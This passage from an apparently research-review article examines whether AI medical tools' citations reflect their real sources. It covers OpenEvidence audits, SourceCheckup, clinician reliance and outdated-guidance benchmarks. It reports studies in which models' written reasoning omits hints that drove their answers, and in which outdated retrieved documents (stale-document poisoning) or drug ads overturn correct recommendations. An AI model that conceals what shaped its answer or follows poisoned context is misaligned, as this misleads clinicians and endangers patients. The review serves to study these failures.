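- **All the single-fact questions.** Strengthening them produced more correct citations when the document was relevant, but also slightly more false ones when it was not. The best setting was an increase of 10%.
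- **Questions that need several documents.** On 6,808 of these, the share with exactly the right citations rose from 0.1% to 2.4%. The share of correct answers also rose, from 55% to 64%.

The trade-off on single-fact questions suggests that these components control how readily the model cites. Strengthening them doesn't make a citation more faithful, because the adjustment doesn't depend on whether the model used the document. The rise in correct answers on harder questions also counts against the idea that citing and answering are separate processes, since changing one evidently changed the other.

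These results all come from one model with 8 billion parameters. The patching used one short document at a time and questions built on a single template, chosen because the two runs gave clear and opposite results. Patching also identifies components that matter without showing how they connect. If a clinician asked about semaglutide and the model had five long passages that all named the drug, name matching would be much less useful for choosing among them. No one has examined how a model makes that choice.

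### What models write about their sources

A reasoning model sometimes names the document it is relying on in the steps it writes before its answer. A reader might hope that this establishes where the answer came from.

Research on written reasoning gives little support for that hope. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) describes two studies, Turpin et al. (2023) and Chen et al. (2025), that put hints about the answer into prompts. Models often answered according to the hint without mentioning it in their reasoning. This suggests that a passage can influence an answer without being cited, an error that neither entailment checks nor planting tests detect. However, the hints were not retrieved documents, and a model may be less likely to mention a hint than a source it has been told to cite.

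*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes the problem as two routes from the prompt to the answer, one through the written reasoning and one that bypasses it. The reasoning may contain everything needed to reach the answer even when the model used the other route. Likewise, a citation can support an answer without being faithful, so reasoning that correctly quotes a guideline doesn't prove that the guideline produced the recommendation.

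*Lie to Me* (2026) cites work that found frequent unfaithful reasoning in ordinary use, not only with artificially planted hints. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* describes reasoning that continues long after the model has settled on its answer. A model that names its source only at that stage may be choosing a document to fit the answer, as in post-rationalization.

Written reasoning is more trustworthy when the model can't solve the problem without it, according to other studies that *Legibility is Not Interpretability* summarizes. A model might need written reasoning to work out a dose from a patient's weight and kidney function. It probably wouldn't need it to look up a standard dose, which it can produce in one step from either its memory or a passage.

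## Citations in the medical answer tools clinicians use

In the experiments described so far, the researchers could edit the documents a model received. Clinicians mostly encounter citations in finished products, which outsiders can query but can't alter. Studies of these products have examined the citations, and a few have looked at how clinicians respond to AI advice.

### How much clinicians use OpenEvidence

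OpenEvidence is a medical search tool that answers clinical questions in prose, with a linked list of references. In October 2026, JAMA published the first large study of its use, by Patel, Finlayson, Jena and colleagues. According to Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine*, monthly active users rose from 355 in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026. Nonalgorithmic's *When the answer will be there* (2026) reports totals of 952,008 US clinicians and about 271 million questions. About a third of physicians' questions were about treatment and management, and fewer than one in seven about diagnosis.

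Depending on the specialty, 35% to 88% of questions fell outside the clinician's own field. Emergency medicine had the highest share, partly because emergency physicians treat problems from every field, and questions about those problems count as outside their own. Clinicians are probably less able to judge a source outside their specialty, so they have more reason to rely on the citation.

*Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026) puts the current volume at more than a million questions a day. If one answer in a hundred had a bad citation, that would be about 10,000 answers a day.

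The JAMA study can't show whether the rate is close to that, because it didn't measure the accuracy of the answers or their effect on patients. Jeannot (2026), in *OpenEvidence*, a French-language summary, also points out that three of the study's authors work for the company and that the JAMA Network licenses content to it. These ties matter more for judgments of quality than for a count of users.

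In the accompanying editorial, Khera, Bibbins-Domingo and Ross warn that a citation is not validation. In Jeannot's summary, a citation does not guarantee that the tool interpreted the source correctly or that the source applies to the patient.

### A model trained on the articles it cites

The text OpenEvidence's language model learned from in training probably overlaps a great deal with the documents it retrieves. A librarians' review, *OpenEvidence* (Martyniuk and McNeil, 2026), lists the company's licensing deals with the New England Journal of Medicine (NEJM), the JAMA Network, the National Comprehensive Cancer Network, Wiley and Cochrane. The company's chief executive has confirmed that it trained the model on the full text of NEJM. When an answer cites an NEJM trial, it is therefore especially hard to tell whether the answer came from the retrieved article or from the model's training.

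The reference list can also change between runs. Martyniuk and McNeil used the tool's in-depth report feature to request cervical screening guidelines for patients aged 18 to 30 on April 15, 2026, and again four weeks later. The first report had 13 references and the second had 23. They did not compare the recommendations, but if the advice stayed the same, the model is unlikely to have needed all ten extra sources to produce it.

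### SourceCheckup

The best-known audit of medical citations is SourceCheckup, which Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References*, published in Nature Communications. It works in four steps:

1. A language model answers a medical question and lists its sources.
2. GPT-4 splits the answer into separate statements.
3. Software downloads the text of the sources.
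4. GPT-4 judges whether the sources support each statement.

Depending on the model, 50% to 90% of the answers contained at least one statement that the sources did not support. Web search helped, but about 30% of the statements from GPT-4o with web search still lacked support, and nearly half of its answers were not fully supported.

Together, these two figures suggest that unsupported statements were concentrated in some answers. If the 30% of statements that lacked support had been spread randomly, only 49% of answers with two statements would have been fully supported, and 17% of answers with five. Medical answers usually contain more than two statements, yet just over half of GPT-4o's were fully supported. A clinician who finds one unsupported statement therefore has reason to be more suspicious of the rest of that answer.

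In the preprint *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (2024), GPT-4 was a reasonable but imperfect judge, agreeing with a panel of doctors 88% of the time. If all the disagreements ran in the same direction, a measured rate of 30% could correspond to a true rate as low as 18% or as high as 42%. The errors probably partly cancelled out, and the doctors will have made mistakes too.

The models in this study are now outdated, so its rates shouldn't be applied to current products. Studies published in September 2026 tested some newer models, but none repeated SourceCheckup's measurement exactly.

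### Real papers with the wrong identifiers

Shin, Lee and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash write 270 review articles on cardiology with web search on, then checked all 8,050 references against PubMed. Yesil Science's *AI models fail at medical citations* (2026), a summary of their preprint, reports problems with 11.5% of GPT-5.5's references, 29.2% of Claude's and 29.6% of Gemini's. The reviews averaged about 30 references each, so a typical GPT-5.5 review would contain three or four problem references, and a typical Claude or Gemini review about nine.

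Only 0.6% of the errors were invented papers. In 77%, the reference had a valid PubMed identifier that belonged to a different article, so a reader who only checked that the link worked would have missed the error.

Yesil Science describes the problem as real papers "cited for claims they never actually made", which is more than the reported check shows. A wrong identifier may be a clerical error in a reference that has the correct title and supports the claim, and even a reference with the right identifier may not support it. The rates can't be compared with SourceCheckup's 30%, because they are rates of faulty references, whereas SourceCheckup counted unsupported statements.

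A wrong identifier may be weak evidence that a reference came from the model's training and not from a page it had just retrieved. Without a page to copy the number from, the model may produce the right title with a plausible but wrong number. But models also make copying errors, and the study didn't test where the numbers came from.

An automated checker that used a language model to verify each reference caught 60 of 62 problems in a set of 270 references that experts had judged. It cleared 98.6% of the sound references, which means it raised about three false alarms. Checking a reference's identity is much easier than checking whether a long guideline supports a qualified recommendation, so the checker may not do as well at the harder task.

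### Correct judgments with unsupported reasons

In *Retrieve-Then-Verify for Evaluating Evidence Support and Hallucination*, Liang, Sheffield and colleagues (2026) gave models the reports they needed to assess 97 clinical trials for risk of bias, meaning the chance that flaws in a trial's design or conduct had distorted its result. Human reviewers had already assessed all 97 trials for a Cochrane review published in 2023.

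The models were GPT-5, o3-mini and GPT-3.5, all from OpenAI. Their judgments matched the reviewers' 42% to 71% of the time on the full scale, and 90% to 98% of the time on a simplified scale that only distinguished broadly right from broadly wrong.

The researchers then checked the reasons behind the judgments. For each claim, a search retrieved the five passages of the trial report that best matched the claim's wording, and GPT-5 decided whether they supported it. Only 60% to 65% of claims had support. GPT-5 had the highest rate of the three models at 64.3%, close to that of the much older GPT-3.5.

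The method may explain some of the gap. Each passage was 1,400 characters long, so the judge received at most 7,000 characters of what was often a much longer report, and support elsewhere in the report would count as missing. Bias assessments also often depend on what a report leaves out. A model that correctly notes that a report omits how treatment assignments were concealed has no sentence to cite. GPT-5 also graded its own work along with that of the other two models.

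Even so, the study shows that accuracy can be a misleading sign of grounding. The models may have reached 90% to 98% accuracy by reading the trials well, but the Cochrane review was already public when OpenAI released GPT-5, so that model could have learned some of the assessments in training. The study did not test this, and its measure of support couldn't detect it.

### Looking for support after the answer

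Some developers use the same kind of check to correct answers before anyone reads them. *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* (Vladika, Domres and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for cancer guidelines, built on GPT-4o. The system retrieves seven passages, writes an answer and splits it into atomic facts, the smallest statements that can be checked separately, such as "Trastuzumab is indicated for HER2-positive breast cancer". For each fact, it runs a new search, retrieves seven passages and decides whether the fact is true. It rewrites any it judges false, up to three times, and then rewrites the whole answer.

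Physicians and a medically trained scientist rated the results on four sets of questions:

| Questions | False facts detected | Flagged facts that were false | Answers improved | Answers made worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prostate cancer, used to develop the system | 78% | 66% | 20% | 8% |
| Prostate and breast cancer | 47% | 100% | 10% | 0% |
| Real tumor board cases | 46% | 85% | 50% | 7.5% |
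| Neurology | 52% | 86% | 7.7% | 3% |

The system improved half of the answers about real patients, which is a substantial benefit. But outside the set used to develop it, it missed about half of the false facts. The hallucination detection rate is 80% in the paper's abstract but between 0% and 50% in the detailed results. Hallucinations made up no more than 2% of the facts in any set, so all of these detection rates are based on only a few cases.

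The system links each fact to the guideline passages that best match it. Vladika and colleagues describe this as tracing the fact back to its source, but they found that the checks worked better with newly retrieved passages than with the ones the model had used to write the answer. When a fact passes the check, its link may therefore lead to a passage the model hadn't seen when it wrote the fact. The link is more likely to be faithful when the system rewrites a false fact, because the passages are then in its input. To tell these two kinds of link apart, a clinician would need to know which facts the system had rewritten.

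*MedCite* (2025) also retrieves and cites in several passes, and its medical citations were more precise and more complete than those of the methods it was compared with.

### Two comparisons that disagree

Two studies in 2026 compared OpenEvidence with general-purpose models. Vishwanath and colleagues, in Nature Medicine in June, found that the general-purpose models did better, while Feng and colleagues found that OpenEvidence did.

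| | Vishwanath and colleagues | Feng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| **Source of the questions** | A hospital's version of ChatGPT | OpenEvidence |
| **Graders** | 12 physicians at one institution | 149 physicians in 36 states |
| **Method** | Scored each answer separately on a four-point scale | Compared two answers at a time, matched to the grader's specialty |
| **Better rated** | General-purpose models | OpenEvidence |

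Each study took its questions from users of one kind of tool, and that kind of tool did better. Feng and colleagues suggest that clinicians may use the two tools for different purposes, which would explain some of the disagreement between the studies. Differences in the graders or the scoring method could also explain some of it, and the data aren't enough to tell these explanations apart.

Neither result shows whose citations are better. Feng and colleagues describe Vishwanath's ratings as covering several clinical dimensions. Benjamin, Masters and colleagues (2026) add in *Promise or Precaution* that OpenEvidence scored lowest on clear communication and left out clinical content. Neither account mentions whether anyone checked claims against the cited sources.

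Feng and colleagues asked physicians which answer had the more authoritative source material and which was easier to verify. On source quality, OpenEvidence's win rate exceeded its loss rate by 38.8 percentage points, its largest lead on any question. In this main analysis, however, the physicians saw the answers with the citations removed, so they could judge the sources only by what the text said about them.

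In an example from the study, two answers about blood tests after weight-loss surgery attribute different schedules to the American Society for Metabolic and Bariatric Surgery. One gives tests every three months in the first year and every six months in the second. The other gives tests every three to six months in the first year and annually after that. Both sound authoritative, and a grader without the citations can't tell which one matches the society's guidance.

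Another third of the physicians did see the citations, and they also preferred OpenEvidence. But across the whole study, physicians took a median of 127 seconds to compare two answers and rate them on five questions, which is hardly enough time to read the answers, let alone open their sources. They also agreed very little about which answer was easier to verify. Kappa, a statistic that is 0% when raters agree no more than chance would predict and 100% when they agree perfectly, was only 9% for this question, compared with 23% to 38% for the others.

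OpenEvidence ran the survey, though the academic authors had no affiliation with the company and agreed on the plan in advance. The company emailed 12,000 physicians, and 1.2% completed the evaluation. About half of the graders already had an OpenEvidence account, and OpenEvidence's lead was smaller among graders without one.

### References that don't suit the patient

Benjamin and colleagues examined whether OpenEvidence adapts to where its user works. In June and July 2025, eleven clinicians in six countries gave it ten standard cases, stating their country and institution each time. In 88% of their 80 ratings, they judged the answer completely or almost entirely accurate.

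The references came overwhelmingly from the United States, and none came from the Global South. OpenEvidence didn't list malaria among the possible diagnoses for a child with a fever in Kenya. Such an answer would be dangerous for that child even if its sources fully supported every statement in it.

The clinicians rated whether the references were appropriate to the case but did not check individual claims against them. Ratings from the US and elsewhere didn't differ detectably, but this comparison is preliminary because the raters were also the study's authors and only three of them worked in the US.

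OpenEvidence has changed since both evaluations. Bruce (2026), in *OpenEvidence’s new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark*, reports three new models in September 2026. Pennic (2026), in *OpenEvidence Launches EvidenceGrade to Bring Real-Time Source Quality Grading to Clinical AI*, describes a new feature that grades the quality of the medical literature. The grades could help a clinician notice that a recommendation rests on a weak study, but they don't show that the study supports the sentence beside it or that the model used the study.

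### What these audits can establish

*When fluency outpaces provenance* separates three questions about a health citation: whether the source exists, whether it supports the claim, and whether it is adequate for the user's situation. The studies above cover different parts of this:

| Study | Source exists and is correctly identified | Source supports the claim | Source suits the question |
|---|---|---|---|
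| Shin and colleagues | Yes | No | No |
| Wu and colleagues (SourceCheckup) | Partly | Yes | No |
| Liang and colleagues | Researchers supplied it | Yes | Researchers supplied it |
| Vladika and colleagues | Researchers supplied it | Yes | Researchers chose the guidelines |
| Benjamin and colleagues | No | No | Yes, by clinicians' ratings |
| Feng and colleagues | No | No | Partly, by impressions of authority |

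Even if the answer to all three of an audit's questions is yes, that doesn't show that the source produced the claim. An audit can sometimes show that the source didn't produce it, because a faithful citation has to be correct. The share of unsupported citations is therefore a minimum for the share of unfaithful ones, apart from errors by the judge. The true share could be higher, depending on how many of the supported claims came from the model's memory, which these audits can't measure.

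Audits that start from the citations will also miss anything that influenced the answer without being cited. *AI chatbot treatment recommendations are swayed by drug ads* (Shryock, 2026) reports a test of 12 models on 33 cases written by physicians. A clearly labeled drug advertisement raised the share of responses that chose the advertised drug from 35% to 47.6%. If a model recommends a drug because of an ad but cites a sound trial that supports it, the answer will pass every citation check. OpenEvidence funds free access with advertising, but this experiment doesn't show that ads affect its answers, because an ad that a clinician sees on the page isn't necessarily in the model's input.

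A record of what a system fetched would give an auditor more evidence. *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (2025) cites research by Strauss and colleagues, who found that assistants with web search often answered without fetching any page, or fetched many and cited few. When an assistant fetches nothing and has no documents from earlier in the conversation, its answer must come from what the model learned in training. This is one of the few cases in which an auditor can tell from ordinary logs what produced the answer.

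No published study has used value substitution or the planting test on OpenEvidence or any other medical answer tool in routine use. The company behind a tool would have to run the tests itself or give researchers a copy of the system with an index they could change.

### Whether clinicians open the sources

Citations help catch errors only if someone reads the sources. No published study reports how often clinicians who use these tools open a cited source. The companies could presumably count clicks, but a click wouldn't show whether the clinician read the relevant passage.

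In interviews for *Exploring the Role of Large Language Models in Primary Care*, physicians in the US and the Netherlands described checking answers against their own knowledge, relying on gut feeling, rereading, and challenging the model with further questions. Some also looked at the references to see whether the sources were reliable, which gave them a sense of security. One used Perplexity, a search assistant, because "I can check which sources it uses". But the list shows the sources the assistant cites, and the laboratory experiments cast doubt on whether those are the sources it uses. Recognizing a source as reputable also doesn't establish that it supports the claim.

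New ways of using these tools may make clinicians less likely to check sources. OpenEvidence now has a voice mode that lets clinicians ask a question and hear the answer without touching a screen, according to PYMNTS's *OpenEvidence Brings Hands-Free Medical AI to 860,000 Clinicians*. This is useful during a procedure, but clinicians can't read a guideline while using the tool hands-free.

Researchers also haven't tested whether citations make clinicians trust an answer more regardless of the citations' quality. Silvello cites evidence that even random citations raised trust, but it concerned users in general, and doctors may be more skeptical or busier. Feng and colleagues came close to the right experiment by randomly assigning physicians to see answers with or without citations. But each physician only chose the better of two answers, and either both had citations or neither did, so the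 design can't show whether citations made an answer more convincing. A trial could show clinicians the same answer with supporting citations, irrelevant ones or none, and record their confidence and which sources they opened.

### How far clinicians follow AI advice

Several trials have measured reliance on AI advice more broadly. *Doctors Trust AI Consultation Advice as Much as Human Advice, Study Finds* (2026) described a randomized study of internal medicine faculty, who rated AI-generated consultation advice as highly as advice from human specialists. They adopted its recommendations at nearly identical rates whichever source they believed it came from. This may be sensible if the advice was equally good, but it means we can't count on physicians to be more careful just because they know an AI wrote the advice. The study compared AI with a specialist as the perceived source, so it can't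 isolate the effect of a citation.

Trials with deliberately wrong advice show more about whether physicians catch errors. *When you work with intelligent machines* (Bihorac, 2026) describes one by Qazi and colleagues in Pakistan. All 44 physicians had taken a 20-hour AI course that covered how to evaluate AI answers. Each worked through six written cases with AI suggestions available. For half of the physicians, three of the suggestions contained planted errors. That group averaged 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the group with accurate suggestions.

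In one case, a woman had drooping eyelids, trouble swallowing and antibodies associated with myasthenia gravis, a disease that weakens the muscles. The AI suggested amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, citing an electromyogram, a test of muscle activity, that was not in the case notes. This is close to a fabricated citation, and a physician could have caught it by rereading a single page. The average scores don't show how many physicians did, or whether the course helped, because everyone took it.

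Showing clinicians the basis for a prediction may not help much either. Bihorac also describes a 2023 study by Jabbour and colleagues, in which 457 US clinicians assessed cases of acute respiratory failure. Systematically biased AI predictions lowered their diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points compared with working unaided. When the researchers also showed them which areas of the chest X-ray the model had used, accuracy barely recovered. A clinician can compare a cited guideline's words directly with the claim, which isn't possible with a highlighted X-ray. But both safeguards work only if the clinician examines what is shown and recognizes when it doesn't justify the conclusion.

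Reliance is harder to measure in routine care, for much the same reason that a citation's influence on an answer is hard to measure. *AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Versus Standard Teleconsultation in Adult Medicine*, a systematic review, includes data from 102,059 virtual primary care visits in which clinicians could see a list of diagnoses from an AI. Clinicians chose a diagnosis from the list in 84.2% of visits and the AI's top diagnosis in 60.9%. The review treats these figures as agreement rather than accuracy, because the clinicians had seen the AI's output before they chose. The figures also don't show how often the list changed a clinician's mind, since a clinician who picked the top diagnosis may already have reached it.

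## Experiments with outdated medical guidance

A clinician can check a citation, find that it fully supports the answer, and still act on outdated advice. The model may have repeated an old recommendation it learned in training, or it may have followed an old document that the search returned. Newer documents can correct what the model learned only if it uses them, but a model that readily uses documents will also follow outdated ones.

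### Testing memory with successive guidelines

Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*, tested what models remember about recommendations that have changed. One example is the Korean Society for the Study of Obesity, which has revised its treatment guideline several times as new drugs arrived. The team built its test, TempoMed-Bench, in four steps:

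1. Software collected 23,195 articles labeled as guidelines from PubMed Central, an archive of full-text medical papers.
2. A language model kept those that a professional society had issued, and looked for earlier guidelines from the same society on the same topic. After corrections, this gave 3,411 guideline histories.
3. Where the collection held the full text of both the latest version and an earlier one, a model extracted recommendations that had changed, and another model checked them. This left 721 differences.
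4. A model turned each difference into a multiple-choice question. The options were the current recommendation, the outdated one, two plausible wrong answers and "I don't know".

The models answered without documents:

| Model | Current | Outdated | Other wrong answers | "I don't know" or invalid | Outdated as a share of current and outdated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 70.7% | 15.1% | 2.9% | 11.4% | 18% |
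| GPT-4.1 | 71.1% | 16.9% | 3.1% | 9.0% | 19% |
| GPT-4o | 45.0% | 7.6% | 1.7% | 45.8% | 14% |
| MedGemma-27B | 53.7% | 15.6% | 6.3% | 24.4% | 22% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 54.9% | 25.3% | 14.0% | 5.8% | 32% |

GPT-5 chose the outdated recommendation about ten times as often as the average wrong option, so most of its errors were probably not random guesses. GPT-4o had the lowest accuracy of the five models because it often declined to answer, which in medicine is usually safer than recommending an outdated treatment. When it did choose either the current or the outdated recommendation, it picked the outdated one less often than the other models did.

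These figures may overstate the models' performance, because each question named the guideline and its year. A clinician who asks how to treat obesity usually doesn't mention either one.

Accuracy fell along a roughly straight line from older to newer guidelines, with no sharp drop at the training cutoff, the date when a model's training data ends. A model's published cutoff is therefore weak evidence of whether it has learned a guideline from the year before that date. Guan and colleagues suggest that older guidelines are better represented in the training data because more papers have cited them.

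### What the guideline recommended in a given year

Clinicians sometimes need an old recommendation, for example to judge whether a treatment was reasonable when it was given. When the researchers changed the year in each question to the year of the earlier guideline, accuracy fell to between 25% and 54% of its level on the current questions.

They interpret this as a sign that models may forget older knowledge in training. But a model that retains both versions and ignores the year would also get these questions wrong, so the test can't distinguish between the two explanations.

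In a further test, models were asked, for each year from 2000 to 2026, whether they agreed with a statement according to the latest guideline at the time. To be correct, a model had to accept the old recommendation until the guideline changed and the new one afterwards. GPT-5 did this for 3.6% of the pairs of old and new recommendations, GPT-4.1 for 1.8%, and three smaller models for none. GPT-5's answers followed no coherent pattern for 78% of the pairs.

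The percentages fit a sample of 55 pairs, so GPT-5 probably got two right. The test is strict because each pair requires 54 consistent answers. If a single inconsistent answer fails a pair, a model with an independent 98% chance of getting each answer right would pass only about a third of the pairs. GPT-5's 3.6% is still far below that.

### Why old findings stay in memory

Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes (2025), in *Facts Fade Fast*, looked for the cause in the training data. They turned 16,501 Cochrane reviews into questions with three possible verdicts: supported, refuted, or not enough information. Cochrane had reviewed 1,535 of the questions more than once, and the verdict changed for 512 of these. One was whether long-term antibiotics help prevent repeated urinary infections in children. The 2011 review found too little evidence to say, while the 2019 review concluded that antibiotics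 may help, though the benefit may be small.

Eight models answered the 512 questions from memory and gave the outdated verdict 32% to 41% of the time. It is hard to conclude from these figures, as the paper does, that the models consistently rely on outdated knowledge. A model choosing at random among the three verdicts would pick the outdated one 33% of the time, and one that always answered "not enough information" would give it 46% of the time. Six models matched the outdated verdicts better than the latest ones, by up to 4.8 F1 points on a 100-point scale, while Llama 3.3 and OLMo 2 matched the latest verdicts better.

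The results by year are more convincing. On the full set of questions, the models' average score was lower for every year after 2016 than for any earlier year. The models' training data ran into 2023, so the cutoff can't explain a decline that began years before.

OLMo 2's training data is public, so Vladika and colleagues could count how often each review is mentioned in it. Mentions fell almost steadily from the oldest reviews to the newest. This fits Guan and colleagues' explanation, since OLMo 2 was trained on text that mentions old reviews more often than new ones. But Vladika and colleagues did not test whether the most-mentioned reviews produced the most outdated answers.

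### Giving the model newer evidence

Fetching newer documents is the obvious remedy when a model's memory lags behind the guidelines. Vladika and colleagues tested a simple version of this by adding the abstract of the top PubMed result to each of the 512 questions. F1 rose by 3 to 16 points in five models, but the best reached only 42. The top result may not have been the latest review, or even a review.

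Guan and colleagues gave two models more capable search tools, ToolUniverse and Biomni, which can look up medical papers as they work:

| Model and tool | Current recommendations | Recommendations from an earlier year |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 alone | 78.1% | 27.4% |
| GPT-4.1 with ToolUniverse | 76.9% | 30.9% |
| GPT-4.1 with Biomni | 79.2% | 29.6% |
| GPT-5 alone | 79.7% | 37.7% |
| GPT-5 with ToolUniverse | 85.3% | 51.9% |
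| GPT-5 with Biomni | 76.6% | 43.6% |

The scores without tools are higher here than in the main test (79.7% against 70.7% for GPT-5), so only comparisons within this table are reliable. For current recommendations, the tools changed accuracy by −3.2 to +5.6 points. They helped more with recommendations from earlier years, probably because a search can find an old guideline that the model reproduces poorly without one.

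In one case, the system retrieved the correct guideline but still gave a wrong answer. A web search had added other documents, and the researchers attribute the error to conflicting information in the retrieved material. A clinician might therefore see the correct guideline listed among the sources for a wrong answer.

*Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (Bergamaschi, Rajput and colleagues, 2026), by Google researchers and a colleague at NYU, tested more realistic questions. The team compared editions of BMJ Best Practice, a reference work for clinicians with a long article, called a monograph, on each condition. Of 283 US topics that BMJ had revised since December 2025, 140 had changed in substance. The team turned those changes into 630 patient cases, and seven Gemini models wrote a management plan for each.

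One case is a 57-year-old man with mildly raised blood pressure and an 8.4% risk of cardiovascular disease over ten years. Under the old guidance, drug treatment started at a risk of 10%, so he would have received only lifestyle advice. A 2025 US guideline lowered the threshold to 7.5%, so he should now receive a drug as well.

On average, 70.9% of plans followed the new guidance when the models had no documents. Web search raised this by 4.6 points, and supplying the revised monograph raised it by 15.0 points, to about 86%. According to Bergamaschi and colleagues, a single search could miss recent revisions or return older sources alongside them. Most of the possible improvement therefore depended on finding the right document. Even when the models had the revised monograph, about one plan in seven departed from the new guidance.

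A Gemini model also graded the plans. It matched physicians' ratings on 89% of a separate set of 200 cases, but nobody has checked its grades on cases about changed guidance. Google's parent company, Alphabet, funded the study, which included no models from other companies.

Developers can also update the model's own memory through further training. Huang, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models*, trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on current guidelines from the National Comprehensive Cancer Network (NCCN). They tested it on 1,992 cases covering 16 types of cancer, asking it to state how far the disease had advanced. Accuracy rose from 57.6% to 64.8% with the best training format, which matches several related cases to one shared list of answers. Other formats reached 61.5% to 62.7%, and basic retrieval without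 extra training reached 59.6%.

Retrieval also lowered the model's score on a separate test of clinicians' questions, from 0.247 to 0.177, while training with the best format raised it to 0.263. These results are a reason to consider retraining a small model, but they don't show that retrieval would do as badly with a large one.

The same study found that benchmarks also go out of date. In MedGUIDE, a benchmark from 2025, only 43.8% of the questions about the most common type of lung cancer had answers that still matched NCCN guidance. A model that gave only current recommendations could score at most about 44% on those questions. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 85.1%, so it must have matched an outdated answer on at least 41% of them, perhaps because the current answer was not always among the choices. Selecting a model by this score would reward outdated answers.

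### When the document is out of date

Bergamaschi and colleagues also gave the models the superseded monograph in place of the revised one. All seven did worse than they had with no document. *HoH* (2025), a benchmark of general knowledge, also showed that outdated passages harmed answers more than having no relevant passage. Adding outdated passages to relevant ones lowered accuracy too.

In *Contradictions in Context*, Javadi, Mirabi and colleagues (2025) asked five models questions about medicines sold in Australia. They gave the models PubMed abstracts published between 1975 and 2025 and used official patient leaflets as the correct answers. The models answered worse when the abstracts contradicted one another. But abstracts can disagree because the underlying studies involved different patients, so the experiment tests conflicting evidence in general, not just outdated evidence.

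*Stale-Document Poisoning* (Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger, 2026) reports the most detailed experiments. It collects 317 cases in which official guidance had reversed: 87 in medicine, 100 in law, 60 in software and 70 in the policies of online platforms. One of the medical reversals concerns beta-blockers, which doctors once gave routinely after a heart attack even when the heart still pumped normally.

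Each model first answered the question without a document. If it gave the current recommendation, the researchers asked again with one outdated document in the input and counted how often the answer was no longer correct:

poisoning rate = answers that became wrong ÷ answers that were right without the document

The rate excludes questions the model already got wrong, so it measures only the harm the document did. This exclusion also helps trace the source of an outdated answer. In ordinary substitution tests, a superseded dose could have come from either the document or the training data. Here the model had just given the current dose, so something about the document made it change its answer, though partly, perhaps, by prompting it to recall the old recommendation.

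If the model cited the outdated document for its new answer, the citation would be correct, because the document supports the answer, and faithful, because the document changed what the model wrote. The citation would therefore pass a perfect audit of where the answer came from, even though the advice was out of date.

### How much the wording matters

The researchers varied the heading above the document and the instruction that followed it. The neutral heading gave only the document's year. The stronger heading called it the "most current" documentation. The instruction, when present, told the model to follow the document if it conflicted with prior knowledge. These are the poisoning rates on medical questions:

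| Wording | Qwen2.5-7B (51 questions) | Llama-3.1-8B (53 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral heading, no instruction | 37% | 30% |
| "Most current" heading, no instruction | 61% | 34% |
| Neutral heading, told to follow | 75% | 66% |
| "Most current" heading, told to follow | 76% | 66% |

With neutral wording, both models kept the right answer in most cases. Adding the instruction under the neutral heading made another 19 of each model's answers wrong and corrected none. The models were following the instruction, so whoever wrote the prompt is at least partly to blame for those errors. RAG systems typically give the model a similar instruction.

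The "most current" heading clearly affected Qwen when there was no instruction. A search product that wrongly labels its results as the latest evidence could have a similar effect.

Larger models were no safer. The next table gives poisoning rates by subject, and for the four open models they all come from prompts with the instruction to follow the document:

| Model | Medicine | Law | Software | Platform policy |
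|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 76% | 62% | 35% | 54% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 85% | 61% | 25% | 41% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 66% | 20% | 29% | 42% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 91% | 35% | 17% | 41% |
| GPT-5.5 | 89% | 26% | 11% | 13% |

GPT-5.5 answered 83 of the medical questions correctly without a document, and adding one outdated document overturned 74 of those answers (89%). Ahmed and colleagues don't state which prompt they used for GPT-5.5. Their standard prompt included an instruction to follow the document, so the 89% should probably be compared with the other figures in the table, not with the 30% and 37% under neutral wording. GPT-5.5's software and policy figures come from only 18 and 15 questions.

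Documents with the current recommendation, supplied in the same format and with the same instruction, corrected 97% to 100% of the medical answers that six open models had got wrong, and turned no right answer wrong. So the outdated documents did harm because of what they recommended, not merely because extra text distracted the models.

Ahmed and colleagues contrast the 97% to 100% for current documents with the poisoning rates and conclude that models can use documents but can't tell which ones to trust. However, the two figures come from different questions. Outdated documents were tested on questions where the model's remembered answer was correct, and current documents on questions where its answer was wrong. Current documents may have done better simply because the wrong answers were easier to change.

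### The same text on two dates

To test whether models account for outdated documents, the researchers varied whether a document still applied while keeping its content the same. They took 50 reversals with a known validity boundary, the date when the old recommendation stopped applying, and asked the same question as of two different dates.

Suppose, as an invented example, that a 2012 document recommends a drug and the recommendation ended in 2021. In one prompt the question is dated 2018, so the document still applies and the old answer is right. In the other, it is dated 2024, so the new answer is right. The document, the question, the two possible answers and the instructions are identical. The measure is

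gap = share of old answers while the document applied − share of old answers afterwards

A model that switches every time gets 1, and one that ignores the dates gets 0, whether it always gives the old answer or always gives the new one.

In another version of the prompts, the researchers stated when the recommendation stopped applying, either in a sentence or in a small table:

| Model | Dates only | Boundary in a sentence | Boundary in a table |
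|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.14 | 0.94 | 1.00 |

The two large models switched correctly on 6 and 7 of the 50 reversals with only the dates, and on 47 to 50 with a stated boundary. The small models improved much less.

The failure with dates alone is weak evidence of bad reasoning. The dates of a 2012 document and a 2024 question don't show whether the recommendation ended in between, because plenty of advice from 2012 still holds. The model needs that information from elsewhere. When the end date is stated, the model only has to compare it with the date of the question.

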